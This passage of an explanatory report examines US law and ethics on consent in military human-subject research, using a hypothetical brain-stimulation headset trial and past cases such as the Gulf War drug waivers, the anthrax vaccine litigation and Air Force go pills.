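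These warnings belong on the form because a study's findings can harm a soldier's career. In the headset study, the recordings might reveal that a company driver's attention lapses far more often than anyone else's, or contain a pattern that suggests epilepsy or a sleep disorder. Either finding could end the driver's time behind the wheel, and an aviator could lose the right to fly. The promise of no penalty protects a soldier who refuses or leaves, but not one who stays and turns out to have a problem. The instruction requires the researchers to disclose the danger but does not forbid the Army to act on what it learns. In many cases the Army should act, since a driver who falls asleep is a danger to others. But the soldier is asked to risk a career as well as health, and a civilian volunteer in a sleep laboratory would seldom face that career risk from an employer.

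### The advice to consult the command

If a study could affect fitness for duty, the form must also tell service members to seek guidance from their command or component before joining. A commander needs to know whether enough alert people will be available for guard duty if a study cuts participants' sleep for a week, and a soldier made unfit by a study the command didn't know about might get into trouble.

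But advising soldiers to consult their captain fits badly with the department's recruitment rules, which keep the captain out of the room so that soldiers can decide without pressure. A soldier who asks for guidance reveals an interest in the study, and may have to reveal a reason for worrying about it, such as bad headaches or a past seizure that is missing from the medical file. If the soldier then doesn't join, the captain in effect learns of the refusal. The captain also can't easily give advice, because almost any honest answer to "should I do this?" would influence the soldier, which the instruction forbids.

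The two rules can be reconciled if "guidance" covers only duty. The captain may then tell a soldier whether the ten nights clash with the duty roster, or how the unit would treat a temporary loss of fitness, but may not give a view on whether to volunteer. The drafters probably meant this, but the instruction doesn't make the distinction. Soldiers have some choice, since the form says "should" and they may turn to the component instead, possibly an office far from their own captain. But a 19-year-old private is unlikely to know which office that is.

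A research team could remove much of the problem at the approval stage. It needs the command's agreement anyway, so it could ask the command for written answers to the obvious questions about duty and give them to all 120 soldiers with the consent form. No soldier would then have to identify themselves by asking. Medical worries are harder to handle this way because they differ from person to person, and a doctor outside the unit would be a better source of advice on them than a commander.

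### Once the study begins

The trial can start once the approvals are complete and the soldiers who want to join have signed consent forms. The university must still report to the department after that. It must notify the department within 30 days if its board approves a change that raises the risk or lowers the benefit of a study that poses more than minimal risk. It has five days to report any unanticipated problem that puts participants at risk.

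The 2011 version required an independent research monitor for studies above minimal risk, a named person who could stop the study or withdraw a participant until the board had looked into the matter. The board now decides whether to require a monitor, and the Department of the Air Force mentions one only for studies where the board has done so. The board should require one for the headset study, because the soldiers' own judgement gets worse as the short nights add up, and the ombudsperson's duty to attend ended with recruitment.

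### International law

*Doctors Playing Gods?* (Moulin, 2021), a study of the law on experimental brain-computer interfaces, found that no treaty deals expressly with human enhancement experiments. Under the laws of war, a state may experiment on civilians and prisoners of war only when their health or medical treatment requires it. US rules similarly prohibit research on detainees and prisoners of war, except for some uses of experimental products as treatment. A captured enemy soldier therefore could not join the headset trial even if he wanted to, though a service member could.

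Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty the United States ratified in 1992, prohibits torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and in particular medical or scientific experiments on anyone without their free consent. It makes no exception for soldiers, and governments may not suspend it even in a public emergency. The article has little direct force in American courts, because the United States ratified the covenant on the understanding that its main articles would not be enforceable there without further legislation.

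Article 7 also doesn't require independent review, which is half of the modern system of protection. Moulin notes that during the drafting Yugoslavia proposed requiring a higher medical institution to approve experiments, but the proposal failed. Countries have since added rules on such approval to their own laws, and Moulin cites more than a dozen of them, including Chile, Nigeria and Singapore. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained in 1992 that people who cannot give valid consent need special protection, especially those in detention. It did not mention soldiers, who can legally consent but may find it hard to refuse.

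Moulin concludes that human rights law permits an experiment if the person consents freely and the risk is proportionate to the benefit. Article 7 does not explicitly state the proportionality condition, but the Nuremberg Code contains a similar limit, that the risk may never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem the experiment is meant to solve. Under Moulin's conditions, the headset study would be unlawful if its risks were disproportionate, even with 120 willing soldiers. It would also be unlawful to enrol a soldier who had felt unable to decline, however safe the headset was. Moulin considers the armed forces separately because of the military hierarchy and because soldiers' work already requires them to risk their lives. The hierarchy can affect whether consent is free, and the dangerous work makes it tempting to treat an experiment's risks as small by comparison.

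Professional guidelines address the soldier's situation more directly than the treaty does. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, last revised in October 2024, calls for particular caution when a possible participant depends on the person seeking consent or may be consenting under duress. In those cases, a qualified person independent of that relationship must seek consent instead. This would bar the unit's own doctor from seeking consent in the headset study, because the soldiers need that doctor for sick notes and fitness certificates. The American ban covers the doctor only if he or she counts as part of the soldiers' chain of command.

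The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), prepared with the World Health Organization, list members of the armed forces, along with medical students, junior hospital staff and the police, as people whose subordinate position may make their consent less voluntary. Such people may hope for better treatment if they agree or fear disapproval or retaliation if they refuse. The guidelines treat either expectation as a problem even when it is unfounded, as when soldiers wrongly believe their captain would punish a refusal. CIOMS wants each research plan to describe how the researchers will protect such people from being conscripted into the study.

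US rules have a similar effect, though they don't label service members vulnerable. The Common Rule's examples of vulnerable people include children, prisoners and people with impaired capacity to decide, but not soldiers, and Instruction 3216.02 gives service members extra protections. An advantage of the US rules is that they set specific duties an inspector can check, such as keeping the captain out of the room. Under the CIOMS approach, the headset researchers would also have to consider effects outside the room, such as whether soldiers who decline will spend ten nights on guard duty in place of those who sleep in the laboratory.

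## When can the military proceed without consent?

The consent form, the ombudsperson and the ban on pressure all depend on a soldier being allowed to refuse. In some circumstances, American law lets an official issue a consent waiver, which allows an intervention without the person's informed consent. Three sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code govern these waivers for service members. Section 980 covers research funded by the defence department. Section 1107 covers drugs that are investigational or that the department gives for a use outside their approved labelling. Section 1107a covers products that have only an emergency authorisation.

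### Research

Section 980 bars the department from funding research on a person as an experimental subject unless that person consents in advance. If researchers intend the study to benefit the subject, a legal representative may consent instead. Congress put similar limits in its yearly defence spending acts from 1972 and made the rule permanent in 1984. In 2001 it allowed the Secretary of Defense to waive the rule for a specific project to develop a medical product that the armed forces need, provided that the project may directly benefit the subject and complies with all other applicable laws. The obvious use is a trial of a treatment for severe bleeding, when the patient is unconscious and no relative can be reached.

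Since December 2023, the Secretary has been able to delegate this power to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, so the official in charge of the department's research can decide which projects may skip consent. The section doesn't require anyone to tell the troops or Congress. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on use of humans as experimental subjects*, updated in April 2026, lists no amendments since December 2023.

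The ban depends on who funds the research, so it might not cover a study that a company paid for in full, although Instruction 3216.02 would still apply if the Army supplied the soldiers. The ban also protects only an "experimental subject", which the instruction defines as someone on whom researchers carry out an intervention or interaction mainly to learn its effect. A study that only analyses existing recordings may fall outside that definition. For such a study, a review board can waive consent under the Common Rule if the risk is minimal and the research couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has its own exception for minimal-risk investigations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*.

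### The Gulf War rule

Section 1107 grew out of the Gulf War. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had stocks of chemical and biological weapons and had already used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population. American planners wanted to give deploying troops a vaccine against botulinum toxin and pyridostigmine bromide, a tablet taken before an attack to make the standard antidotes to nerve gas, particularly soman, work better. Doctors already prescribed pyridostigmine for a muscle disease, at average doses more than six times the military one, and laboratory workers had received the vaccine for over 20 years. But the FDA had approved neither product for protecting troops, and researchers could not run the decisive trial because it would have meant poisoning volunteers.

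Both products therefore counted as investigational drugs, and giving them to soldiers required each soldier's consent. The exception then in force covered patients in mortal danger who could not communicate. Healthy soldiers waiting in Saudi Arabia did not qualify, so the department asked for a new exception on 30 October 1990.

The Department of Defense's letter, printed in FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990), remains the most persuasive case for waivers. If a soldier refuses a tablet that protects against nerve gas and the enemy uses the gas, the soldier may die, and the rest of the unit is in more danger. The department argued that a commander could not excuse the soldier from the mission or defensibly send the soldier into danger unprotected. It accepted the need for consent in peacetime but argued that personal preference had to give way in combat, because soldiers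 who refused protection would still face the danger.

The letter also mentioned a commonly used drug that the department wanted in a weaker tablet, which FDA had not approved, to preserve soldiers' alertness. Cognitive performance was already one reason for using unapproved products, though the aim here was to avoid impairing it.

A RAND study posted on GulfLINK, the defence department's website on Gulf War illnesses, argued more broadly that commanders' authority over what troops wear and how they train also covers orders to take medicines or vaccines. This argument is convincing for an approved vaccine but weaker for an unapproved product, because the order then rests on a judgement about safety and effectiveness that the regulator has not yet made.

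FDA agreed with the department and issued an interim rule on 21 December 1990. The rule let the FDA commissioner decide, one drug at a time, that consent was "not feasible" in a specific operation involving combat or the immediate threat of it. A review board had to approve first, there had to be no satisfactory alternative, and withholding the drug had to be against the soldiers' best interests. A waiver expired after a year, or earlier if the operation ended. FDA granted one for the tablets on 31 December and one for the vaccine on 8 January 1991.

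Three days later a soldier in Saudi Arabia, represented by the advocacy group Public Citizen, sued under the name John Doe. A district judge dismissed the case within three weeks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Unapproved Drugs Cleared for Troops*, the judge saw the use of the drugs as "strategic military decisions" and not as research on unwilling people. In *John Doe v. Louis W. Sullivan* (1991), the D.C. Circuit also ruled against the soldier, but on different grounds. It held that judges could review the rule, then upheld it. The court reasoned that "not feasible" could reasonably include "impracticable" in combat, and that the safety of fellow troops and the success of the operation could outweigh a soldier's constitutional interest in refusing treatment. Judge Clarence Thomas dissented because the war had ended and, in his view, so had the dispute.

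Doe had also invoked section 980. The court answered that the section limits the defence department, whereas FDA issued the rule. It did not decide whether section 980 barred the department from requesting or using a waiver. The court also accepted that some future use of the rule might violate the Constitution.

### What happened in the Gulf

The waivers depended on the department's promises about information and records, many of which it broke. FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999) reports that troops did not receive the promised information sheet on pyridostigmine, and at least some of them took the wrong amount or ignored orders to take it. The lapse therefore weakened the protection that had justified the waiver. The tablets also lacked the agreed label, and the department failed to collect and report side effects promptly.

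The plan also required medical staff to enter each dose of botulinum vaccine in the soldier's immunisation record, but they did not. After the fighting, the department told FDA that commanders in the Gulf had decided to make the vaccine voluntary. FDA concluded that the waiver no longer applied if soldiers could refuse, and that the department should therefore have obtained and documented their consent. The department had not routinely done so.

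FDA also learned that one military review board had recommended giving the vaccine only with consent before a different military board approved its use without consent. It is unclear whether the second board knew of the first board's recommendation. If a department can take a refused request to another of its own boards, oversight is much weaker than the formal approval requirement suggests.

Public Citizen argued that pyridostigmine could make the standard antidotes less effective if the enemy used sarin or VX instead of soman, and that the information prepared for the troops omitted this. If so, whether the tablet protected the unit depended on which gas Iraq chose, and soldiers had good reason to want to know that.

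Many veterans later reported illnesses that doctors struggled to diagnose, and some blamed the two products. The RAND study on GulfLINK found that the data did not support this claim, but in 2008 a federal advisory committee on Gulf War illnesses named pyridostigmine as a cause. Poor records of who took what made the question harder to settle.

### From the commissioner to the President

Section 1107 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1997, required the Department of Defense to notify troops when it asks or orders them to take an investigational drug or a drug not approved for the intended use. The original version allowed notice up to 30 days after the first dose. In 1998 Congress removed that option and took the power to waive consent away from the FDA. Now only the President may waive consent, in writing, and only for a particular military operation. The Secretary of Defense must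 personally request the waiver and must tell the congressional defence committees if the President grants it.

The written notice must state that the drug is investigational or unapproved for this use, why the department is giving it, and its possible side effects, including those from interactions with other drugs. Troops must receive the notice before the first dose, even if the President has waived consent. Their medical records must show both the drug and the notice.

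When FDA asked the public what to do with the 1990 rule, it received 134 comments, 119 of them in favor of repeal. In 1999, FDA replaced the rule with one that requires the Secretary of Defense to certify 18 conditions. The conditions include a substantial risk of a life-threatening chemical, biological, nuclear or similar exposure, a system that can track each dose to the person who received it, and medical follow-up. The review board must include at least three members from outside the federal government.

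President Clinton's Executive Order 13139, of September 1999, set out how the Secretary of Defense asks the President to waive consent. The Secretary must describe the threat and include the review board's minutes and voting record. The FDA commissioner certifies whether the request adequately addresses the conditions for a waiver, and the President's national security and science advisers give a joint opinion. A waiver lasts at most a year. The department must publish a notice of it as soon as secrecy allows, and its inspector general helps monitor how the waiver is used. The order gives soldiers no right they could enforce in court.

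Congress has weakened the statutory limits on waiving consent. It originally let the President waive consent if obtaining it was not feasible, was against the service member's best interests, or was not in the interests of national security. For the first two reasons, the President had to apply FDA's conditions. In 2004 Congress deleted those two, leaving only national security, which has no statutory criteria. The executive order still directs the President to consider FDA's conditions, but a president can change it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) still listed all three reasons. According to the Pink Sheet's *FDA military informed consent rule back to drawing board*, FDA prepared a final version of its interim rule and then withdrew it.

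No president is publicly known to have signed a waiver under section 1107.

### The anthrax vaccine

The largest dispute about section 1107 was over a programme that the department said needed no waiver. In 1998 it began ordering troops to take an anthrax vaccine that regulators had licensed in 1970. People can catch anthrax through the skin, by eating contaminated food or by breathing in spores, and a weapon would spread it through the air. The main evidence for the vaccine came from a 1950s trial with 1,249 workers at goat hair mills. Of the 26 who fell ill, only five had inhaled anthrax. None of the five had received the vaccine, but an expert panel advising the FDA considered the number too small to judge whether the vaccine protected against inhaled anthrax.

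In 1996 the manufacturer applied to study the vaccine as an investigational product, aiming to add inhaled anthrax to the label. But the department maintained that the licence already covered inhaled anthrax, and an FDA official wrote in 1997 that this interpretation was "not inconsistent with the current label".

In *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2003), six service members and civilian contract employees challenged the Defense Department's mandatory anthrax vaccinations in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Emmet Sullivan found the vaccine investigational for use against inhalation anthrax and barred the department from giving it without consent or a presidential waiver. The department warned that this would harm readiness, and Sullivan replied that it could ask the President for a waiver if the emergency was real.

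Eight days later FDA declared the vaccine safe and effective against every form of anthrax. In *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Sullivan called the timing "arguably highly suspicious" but lifted the injunction for everyone except the six plaintiffs. That October, in the same court's *John Doe #1 v. Donald H. Rumsfeld* (2004), he struck down FDA's declaration and extended the injunction to everyone in the programme. He ruled on procedure and did not decide whether the vaccine worked. FDA's 1985 proposal had concerned people who worked with hides and hair, so the public had never had a chance to comment on protection against anthrax used as a weapon.

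The department then obtained an emergency authorisation, and Sullivan allowed it to offer the shots to volunteers. By then more than 1.3 million people had received them, according to *Judge OKs optional anthrax shots for troops*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Hundreds of troops had refused, and the military had punished some of them or forced them out. The FDA repeated its finding in December 2005, this time after public comment, and the department later made the vaccine compulsory again for many troops.

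### Emergency-use products and COVID-19

An emergency authorisation lets FDA release a product before the evidence is complete. Casciotti (2022) traced the idea partly to RAND, which suggested after the Gulf War that products the military needs could receive a limited form of approval. One condition of an emergency authorisation is that recipients are told they may accept or refuse the product. Under section 1107a of the U.S. Code, only the President may waive that condition for service members, after determining in writing that compliance is not in the interests of national security.

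If the President does so and the Secretary of Defense finds that time is too short, troops may receive the information about the product up to 30 days after they take it. If a service member has died, the information goes to the next of kin. Congress abolished late notice for investigational drugs in 1998 but allowed it again for emergency products in 2003. The notice and waiver rules of section 1107 do not apply when an authorisation is based on the Secretary of Defense's finding of a military emergency.

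COVID-19 vaccines led to a dispute over section 1107a. The Defense Department began offering them to troops under emergency authorisations in December 2020, and many declined. In July 2021 Justice Department lawyers advised that the emergency law requires only that people be told they can refuse, and does not stop institutions from penalising refusal. President Biden never waived the option to refuse. The Defense Department waited until FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine on 23 August 2021 and ordered vaccination the next day. Some service members sued, arguing that they could refuse because the doses on their bases still carried the emergency label. The department answered that the two versions were medically interchangeable. It discharged more than 8,000 people for refusing before Congress made it end the requirement in January 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to offer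 them reinstatement.

Critics of waivers worry about mission creep, the gradual spread of an exception beyond its original purpose. The legal history gives them some support. An exception for two drugs in one war became a standing power, the test for using it became vaguer, and a version for emergency products followed. In December 2017 Congress went further and gave the defence department its own emergency-use authority for products against "agents of war", then repealed it the same day in a separate act that left the decision with FDA. But presidents have not used the waivers, and both mass vaccination orders relied on the claim that the product was already approved. The department's power to say which category a product belongs to has so far affected troops more than the President's power to waive consent.

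### Could any route reach the headset?

The waiver power in section 1107a was unchanged in the U.S. Code as of April 2026, and an August 2025 edition lists no changes to section 1107 since 2004. The three routes are therefore as follows.

| | Section 980 | Section 1107 | Section 1107a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Defense, or the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | President | President |
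| Test | The forces need the medical product, the project may directly benefit the subject, and it obeys all other laws | Obtaining consent is not in the interests of national security | Telling troops they may refuse is not in the interests of national security |
| Products | Medical products under study with department funds | Investigational drugs, in a particular military operation | Drugs, devices and biological products with an emergency authorisation |
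| Notice to troops | No requirement in this section | In writing, before the first dose | Before use, or up to 30 days later if time is too short |

Section 980's ban applies because the headset study would spend Army money on experimental subjects. A sponsor could plausibly call the headset a medical product, since the legal definition of a device includes instruments meant to affect how the body functions. Direct benefit is much harder to show. The 120 soldiers are healthy, some may wear a sham device, and the study itself causes the tiredness that the headset is supposed to relieve. The researchers could give everyone the same benefit by letting them sleep. Even if the Secretary accepted the argument, the project would still have to obey all other laws, including the Common Rule, which requires consent for a study above minimal risk when the participants are awake and able to give it.

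Section 1107 covers only drugs, as do the executive order and FDA's rule, so a president could not use it to order soldiers to wear a brain stimulator. The limit also leaves soldiers with less protection, because the duties to give written notice and record the use don't apply to devices. A soldier who takes an alertness pill for an unapproved purpose at the department's request must receive a written warning about side effects, but section 1107 has no equivalent rule for a soldier who wears a brain stimulator.

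Section 1107a is the only presidential waiver that could apply to neurotechnology, because an emergency authorisation can cover a "drug, device, or biological product" under the U.S. Code's *Authorization For Medical Products For Use In Emergencies*. In July 2020 the FDA authorised a handheld vagus nerve stimulator for breathing trouble in some COVID-19 patients. Air Force researchers have tested the same type of stimulator on sleep-deprived volunteers to see whether it keeps them alert.

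FDA may authorise a product for emergency use only against a serious or life-threatening disease or condition, and the emergency must involve an agent that can cause it. Ordinary tiredness from a night schedule doesn't qualify. Since 2017 the agent need not be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear if it poses an imminent and specific threat to the lives of American forces. In 2018 FDA used the wider wording to authorise freeze-dried plasma for troops bleeding from wounds, including those from firearms and explosives. A headset that treated the mental effects of nerve gas or detected brain injury after a blast might qualify, and a president could then remove the soldiers' option to refuse it. The authorisation would cover only that medical purpose, so commanders could not rely on it to keep the headsets on uninjured troops to sharpen their attention.

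The ten-night trial can't use this route, because an emergency authorisation allows people to use a product for a stated purpose but doesn't replace the rules on testing it. A sponsor who wanted to avoid asking for consent would have a better chance arguing that the headset exercise was not research.

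## When does a new device fall outside the research rules?

A sponsor needs no presidential signature or finding of an emergency to argue that an exercise is not research. Instruction 3216.02 protects people in "human subject research", which means a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge (conclusions that hold beyond the people and occasion studied) from information about living individuals. A sponsor can't avoid the instruction by changing the budget line, classifying the project or moving it abroad. But if the activity fits one of the categories the instruction excludes, the soldiers lose the consent form, the ombudsperson and the review board.

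### What the instruction excludes

The Department of the Air Force reprints the full list of exclusions, and Michigan State University's guide to the July 2025 version repeats most of it word for word. Each exclusion has a sensible purpose.

The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines operational test and evaluation as the field testing of weapons, equipment or munitions "under realistic combat conditions". It shows whether typical military users can fight with the equipment. Under the U.S. Code's *10 USC 2399*, since renumbered section 4171, a major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate initial production until this testing is complete. The test needs ordinary users because testing a radio only on enthusiasts would reveal little about how well a normal platoon could use it.

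Force health protection covers the diagnosis, treatment and prevention of injury and disease among troops, including health surveillance. Military doctors must be able to vaccinate a unit or trace an outbreak without writing a research protocol. The instruction also excludes ordinary medical care and checks on its quality.

Compliance monitoring includes drug testing, workplace safety reviews and computer network monitoring. Drug tests would be useless if people could decline them without consequence.

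Internal programme evaluation covers user surveys and outcome reviews designed solely to assess the defence department's own programmes, if the results are only for the officials who run or oversee those programmes. An army needs such evaluations to find out, for example, whether its marksmanship course works.

Authorised operational activities are those carried out solely to give the forces information they need to deter war and protect national security. Intelligence officers systematically collect information about living people, and they can't ask an adversary for consent. The head of a service, the Secretary of Defense or a delegate must approve these activities. The Air Force holds that research designed to produce generalizable knowledge is never "solely" in support of the mission, so it can't qualify. Without that narrow reading the category could be dangerous, since the Army might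 have described its LSD interrogations of 1961 and 1962 as operational activities.

Every exclusion except the one for operational testing contains the word "solely" or the phrase "sole purpose". For example, the exclusion for medical care no longer applies if a doctor treats patients partly to publish a comparison of two treatments. The instruction sets no such limit on operational testing and excludes whatever meets the legal definition. A sponsor with a research question therefore has the most to gain from calling a project operational testing.

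### Who decides

A commander cannot decide that an activity is not research. When the department does the work itself, only designated federal staff in its research protection offices can make that decision. In the Air Force, these are review boards and exemption determination officials, who must give a brief written justification and have no conflict of interest. Air Force institutions also send a central office a yearly list of the activities they judged not to be research, and the office can ask for a sample of the decisions. When a university does the work, it makes its own determination and submits it, with the protocol, to the department's human research protection official.

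These officials can only judge the cases they receive, and a commander who regards a headset as training equipment has no obvious reason to ask them. In 1953 the Army never sent Operation TOP HAT for approval because it considered the operation ordinary duty. The Air Force has tried to close this gap by requiring its institutions to have procedures for checking, before any test event, whether the activity is likely to include research on people. The requirement is in the second strictest of the Air Force's four grades, so it can be waived, but not easily. It is a good rule, but it comes from the Air Force's supplement, so it doesn't bind an Army battalion trying out headsets.

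### The headset under three labels

As described so far, the headset study is clearly a trial, because it is meant to answer a question about tired people in general. It would also not meet the definition of an operational test, because nights in a laboratory are not realistic combat conditions.

The sponsor could change that by moving the ten nights to a field exercise, dropping the sham device and asking whether the headset is suitable for infantry on night duty. The soldiers would lose the same sleep and receive the same stimulation, and the researchers would still get recordings of every lapse. Alternatively, the Army could buy the headsets and issue them. The table compares the protections the research rules would give the wearer in each case.

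| | Trial | Operational test | Issued equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Review board, research protection official and command | Testers and command | Command |
| Can a soldier decline? | Yes, without penalty | Only if the command allows it | Only if the command allows it |
| Information | Consent form stating purpose, risks and possible effects on a career | Whatever briefing the testers provide | Whatever instructions come with the device |
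| Independent person at recruitment | Ombudsperson, for group recruitment above minimal risk | Not required | Not required |
| Changes to the device or procedure | Board must approve them first | No board approval | No board approval |

The army's ordinary safety rules and medical care would still cover soldiers in the operational test or with issued headsets. The FDA's requirements for consent and board review are separate from the instruction and apply if the headset counts as an unapproved medical device and the exercise is a clinical investigation of its safety or effectiveness. For a brain stimulator, these requirements may be the strongest protection left once the department has called the exercise a test.

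### Go pills

The US Air Force's use of amphetamines shows how a product can be studied in one setting and used routinely in another. The New York Times' *Bombing Error in Afghanistan Puts a Spotlight on Pilots' Pills* (2003) describes three studies in the 1990s in which researchers kept helicopter pilots awake for 40 hours, then gave them a placebo or 10 milligrams of Dexedrine, a brand of dextroamphetamine. The pilots flew set manoeuvres better on the drug in all three studies, two in simulators and one in real flight. The Air Force did not prescribe the pills to its own helicopter pilots, but it offered them to fighter pilots on flights of more than eight hours and to two-pilot bomber crews on flights of more than twelve.

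*Program keeps pilots awake, alert* (Elliott, 2003), the official account, describes a medical programme in which a doctor prescribes the drug and each pilot first completes a testing protocol to show how it affects them. This testing isn't research as the instruction defines it, because it is meant to decide whether one person can safely take the pill. A colonel quoted in the article said that pilots took the drug with "full consent" and could leave it behind.

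The Air Force's consent form told pilots that taking Dexedrine was voluntary, but it also said that a commander, on a flight surgeon's advice, could find a pilot who declined the drug unfit for a particular mission. Air Force officials told the New York Times that nobody forced pilots to take the pills, but that agreeing to carry them was one of many criteria for approving a pilot to fly. The colonel's account can also be true, since a pilot could leave the pills behind and then be kept from flying.

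Grounding pilots who refuse a stimulant is defensible as a safety measure, because a responsible commander should not send up a pilot who is likely to fall asleep over enemy territory without one. In a trial, however, a clause allowing this would be very hard to justify, because under the Common Rule people must be able to refuse without penalty. The pilots' consent form looked like a research volunteer's but lacked the protection that makes refusal practical.

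The form came under scrutiny after 17 April 2002, when Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach of the Illinois Air National Guard bombed Canadian soldiers training at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar, killing four and wounding eight. At a hearing in January 2003 on whether to court-martial the pilots for involuntary manslaughter, Umbach's lawyer argued that Dexedrine pills might have impaired their judgement, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing*. The defence also maintained that the men had felt they must take the drug or lose the mission. Its main argument was that nobody had told the pilots about the Canadian exercise.

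The proceedings did not settle whether the form produced valid consent. According to Go Flight Medicine's *Tarnak Farm*, the criminal charges had been dropped by June 2003. Umbach received a reprimand and retired, and Schmidt accepted a non-judicial hearing before a general instead of a court-martial. No court therefore ruled on the pressure the pilots described or on whether the drug contributed to the bombing. Scientists outside the military told the New York Times that nobody could know how the drug affected the pilots that night without knowing how tired they were, how many days they had been taking it and how strongly they reacted to it.

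Routine use also produced poor evidence about side effects. An Air Force survey of Gulf War pilots, posted on GulfLINK (1996), found that 61% of those who used go pills considered them essential to the mission. The summary states that pilots reported no adverse side effects, but it also lists one suspected case of nausea, two of jitteriness and one of spatial disorientation while flying on instruments. Spatial disorientation can kill a pilot, so a review board would have wanted someone to follow up that case. But as an internal user survey, it would fit today's exclusion for programme evaluation.

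The 1992 decision to stop issuing the pills had no better scientific basis. General Merrill McPeak, then the Air Force's chief of staff, told the New York Times that he had "absolutely no science" behind the ban and had acted on personal experience. The Air Force brought Dexedrine back in 1996. The US Navy's guide for flight surgeons, *Performance Maintenance During Continuous Flight Operations* (Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center, 2000), accepted stimulants only in combat or exceptional circumstances, with the squadron commander's authorisation. It included a consent form for testing the drugs on a pilot beforehand. *Navy: No to "Go Pills"* (Military.com, 2003) reported that Navy pilots used the pills three times in the first two years. The two services fly different missions, but such a large gap suggests that custom, as well as necessity, affected how often pilots took amphetamines.

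### The Halo Sport and wellness devices

The Halo Sport stimulator, which anyone could buy, raised the same problem. It looked like a pair of headphones and targeted the motor cortex, which controls movement, for about 20 minutes. The manufacturer claimed that training would then take effect faster. The admiral in charge of the US Navy's special operations forces publicly asked industry for cognitive enhancement technology, and in 2017 the Navy confirmed that some of its operators were trying the headset.

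A Navy spokesman described the users as volunteers and spoke of encouraging early results and further studies. Researchers use these terms, but the Navy could also have labeled the project a user evaluation of commercial equipment, with results only for its own officials. It is unclear which label the Navy used or whether a review board saw the plan. An operator in a small, competitive unit had good reason to want to know, since volunteers have a right to withdraw only if research rules or a commander's promise guarantees it.

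Commercial devices also reach troops more easily when the FDA chooses not to regulate them. Under its policy on general wellness products, last revised in January 2026, the agency does not intend to check whether low-risk products comply with the rules for medical devices. To qualify, a product must make only general wellness claims, such as better concentration, and must not be invasive, implanted or dependent on a technology that is risky without regulatory controls. The 2026 revision clarified that some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure can qualify.

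A headband that only records EEG and displays a concentration score could plausibly qualify for the FDA's policy on low-risk devices. A brain stimulator is much less likely to, and the FDA's guidance has used a neurostimulation product sold to improve memory as an example of a device that is not low risk. The closed-loop headset should therefore fall outside the policy, however its maker advertises it.

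The FDA's wellness policy covers how products are regulated, not whether an activity counts as research. If a university compares wellness headbands on 120 soldiers to learn about attention, the Common Rule still applies. Soldiers have the least protection when a commander buys a wellness product and issues it to them, because neither the FDA nor a review board has looked at it.

### Software that changes after issue

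The distinction between testing and use is clearest for equipment that stays the same. Soldiers wear the same helmet that testers examined and the Army accepted. A closed-loop headset, however, depends on software that the supplier can replace overnight. Suppose the Army issues the headset, and the supplier collects recordings from the soldiers, retrains the AI that detects lapses of attention, and sends out a new version. The soldiers are then wearing a device that the operational test did not cover, and they are supplying data for the next version without having joined a study.

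The supplier may also send the new version to half the company first and compare the two halves. Software firms do this routinely to catch faults, but it has the structure of a controlled experiment. Whether the instruction applies depends on the purpose of the comparison, although the soldiers' experience is the same in each case. If the results go only to the officials responsible for the headset programme, the exclusion for internal evaluation may cover the comparison. That exclusion should not apply if the supplier uses the results to improve a product it sells to other customers. Even then, the comparison may not count as research if the supplier seeks only a better product and not more general knowledge.

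In a trial, the board would have to approve a change to the stimulation before it took effect. The FDA can partly address future changes to medical devices that use AI by approving in advance a manufacturer's plan for making and testing them. The instruction does not require a similar plan for a headset that the Army has already issued.

### The case for leaving commanders alone

Commanders have a serious objection to requiring a review board for every equipment assessment. Armies constantly issue and assess boots, radios, sights and vehicles, many of them dangerous. If each assessment needed a board, useful equipment would arrive late and soldiers could die waiting for it. Boards are not trained to judge tactics, and if each soldier could refuse a new radio, the platoon could not communicate. Commanders are already responsible for their troops' safety. They also need to know whether equipment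 works, and burdensome rules would encourage them to issue it without evaluating it.

This is convincing for radios, and it justifies having the exclusions. It is weaker for a device that works by altering the wearer's brain, particularly when its long-term effects are unknown, because the wearer is then part of what the army is testing. Commanders can judge whether a headset suits night patrols, but they have no special knowledge of what repeated stimulation does to a healthy brain. Chatham House (2020), a British policy institute, considered a similar question about drugs and suggested allowing performance enhancers in life-or-death situations, for strategically exceptional missions, or to restore normal performance, but not routinely or as an excuse for poor planning. Routinely issuing stimulation headsets to cover a short-handed night roster would fail that last condition.

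The objection about delay is also mistaken because determining whether an exercise needs a review board is separate from the board's review. One trained official can make that determination from a short description of a planned headset exercise. For most equipment, no board would be needed and the commander could carry on.

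## Can a service member freely refuse?

If the headset exercise counts as research, each of the 120 soldiers has a right to decline, but may not dare to use it. Some scholars doubt that military life lets soldiers refuse freely, others think soldiers can decide as well as anyone else, and some argue that enlistment settles part of the question in advance. Few researchers have asked soldiers themselves whether they feel free to refuse.

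### Are soldiers a vulnerable group?

Latheef and Henschke (2020) argue in *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?* that the purpose and setting of a cognitive enhancement can undermine a soldier's ability to refuse it. They attribute this vulnerability to the soldier's situation rather than the soldier's mind. Some of it is institutional, because superiors in a formal hierarchy can punish disobedience. Some of it, which they call differential vulnerability, comes from informal power, such as the opinion of teammates. Soldiers also have little privacy, so if a unit tries out an enhancement for a particular operation, the whole team will probably know who accepted it. Latheef and Henschke don't equate soldiers with prisoners, but they think consent from either group raises a similar doubt, because the institution may have produced it.

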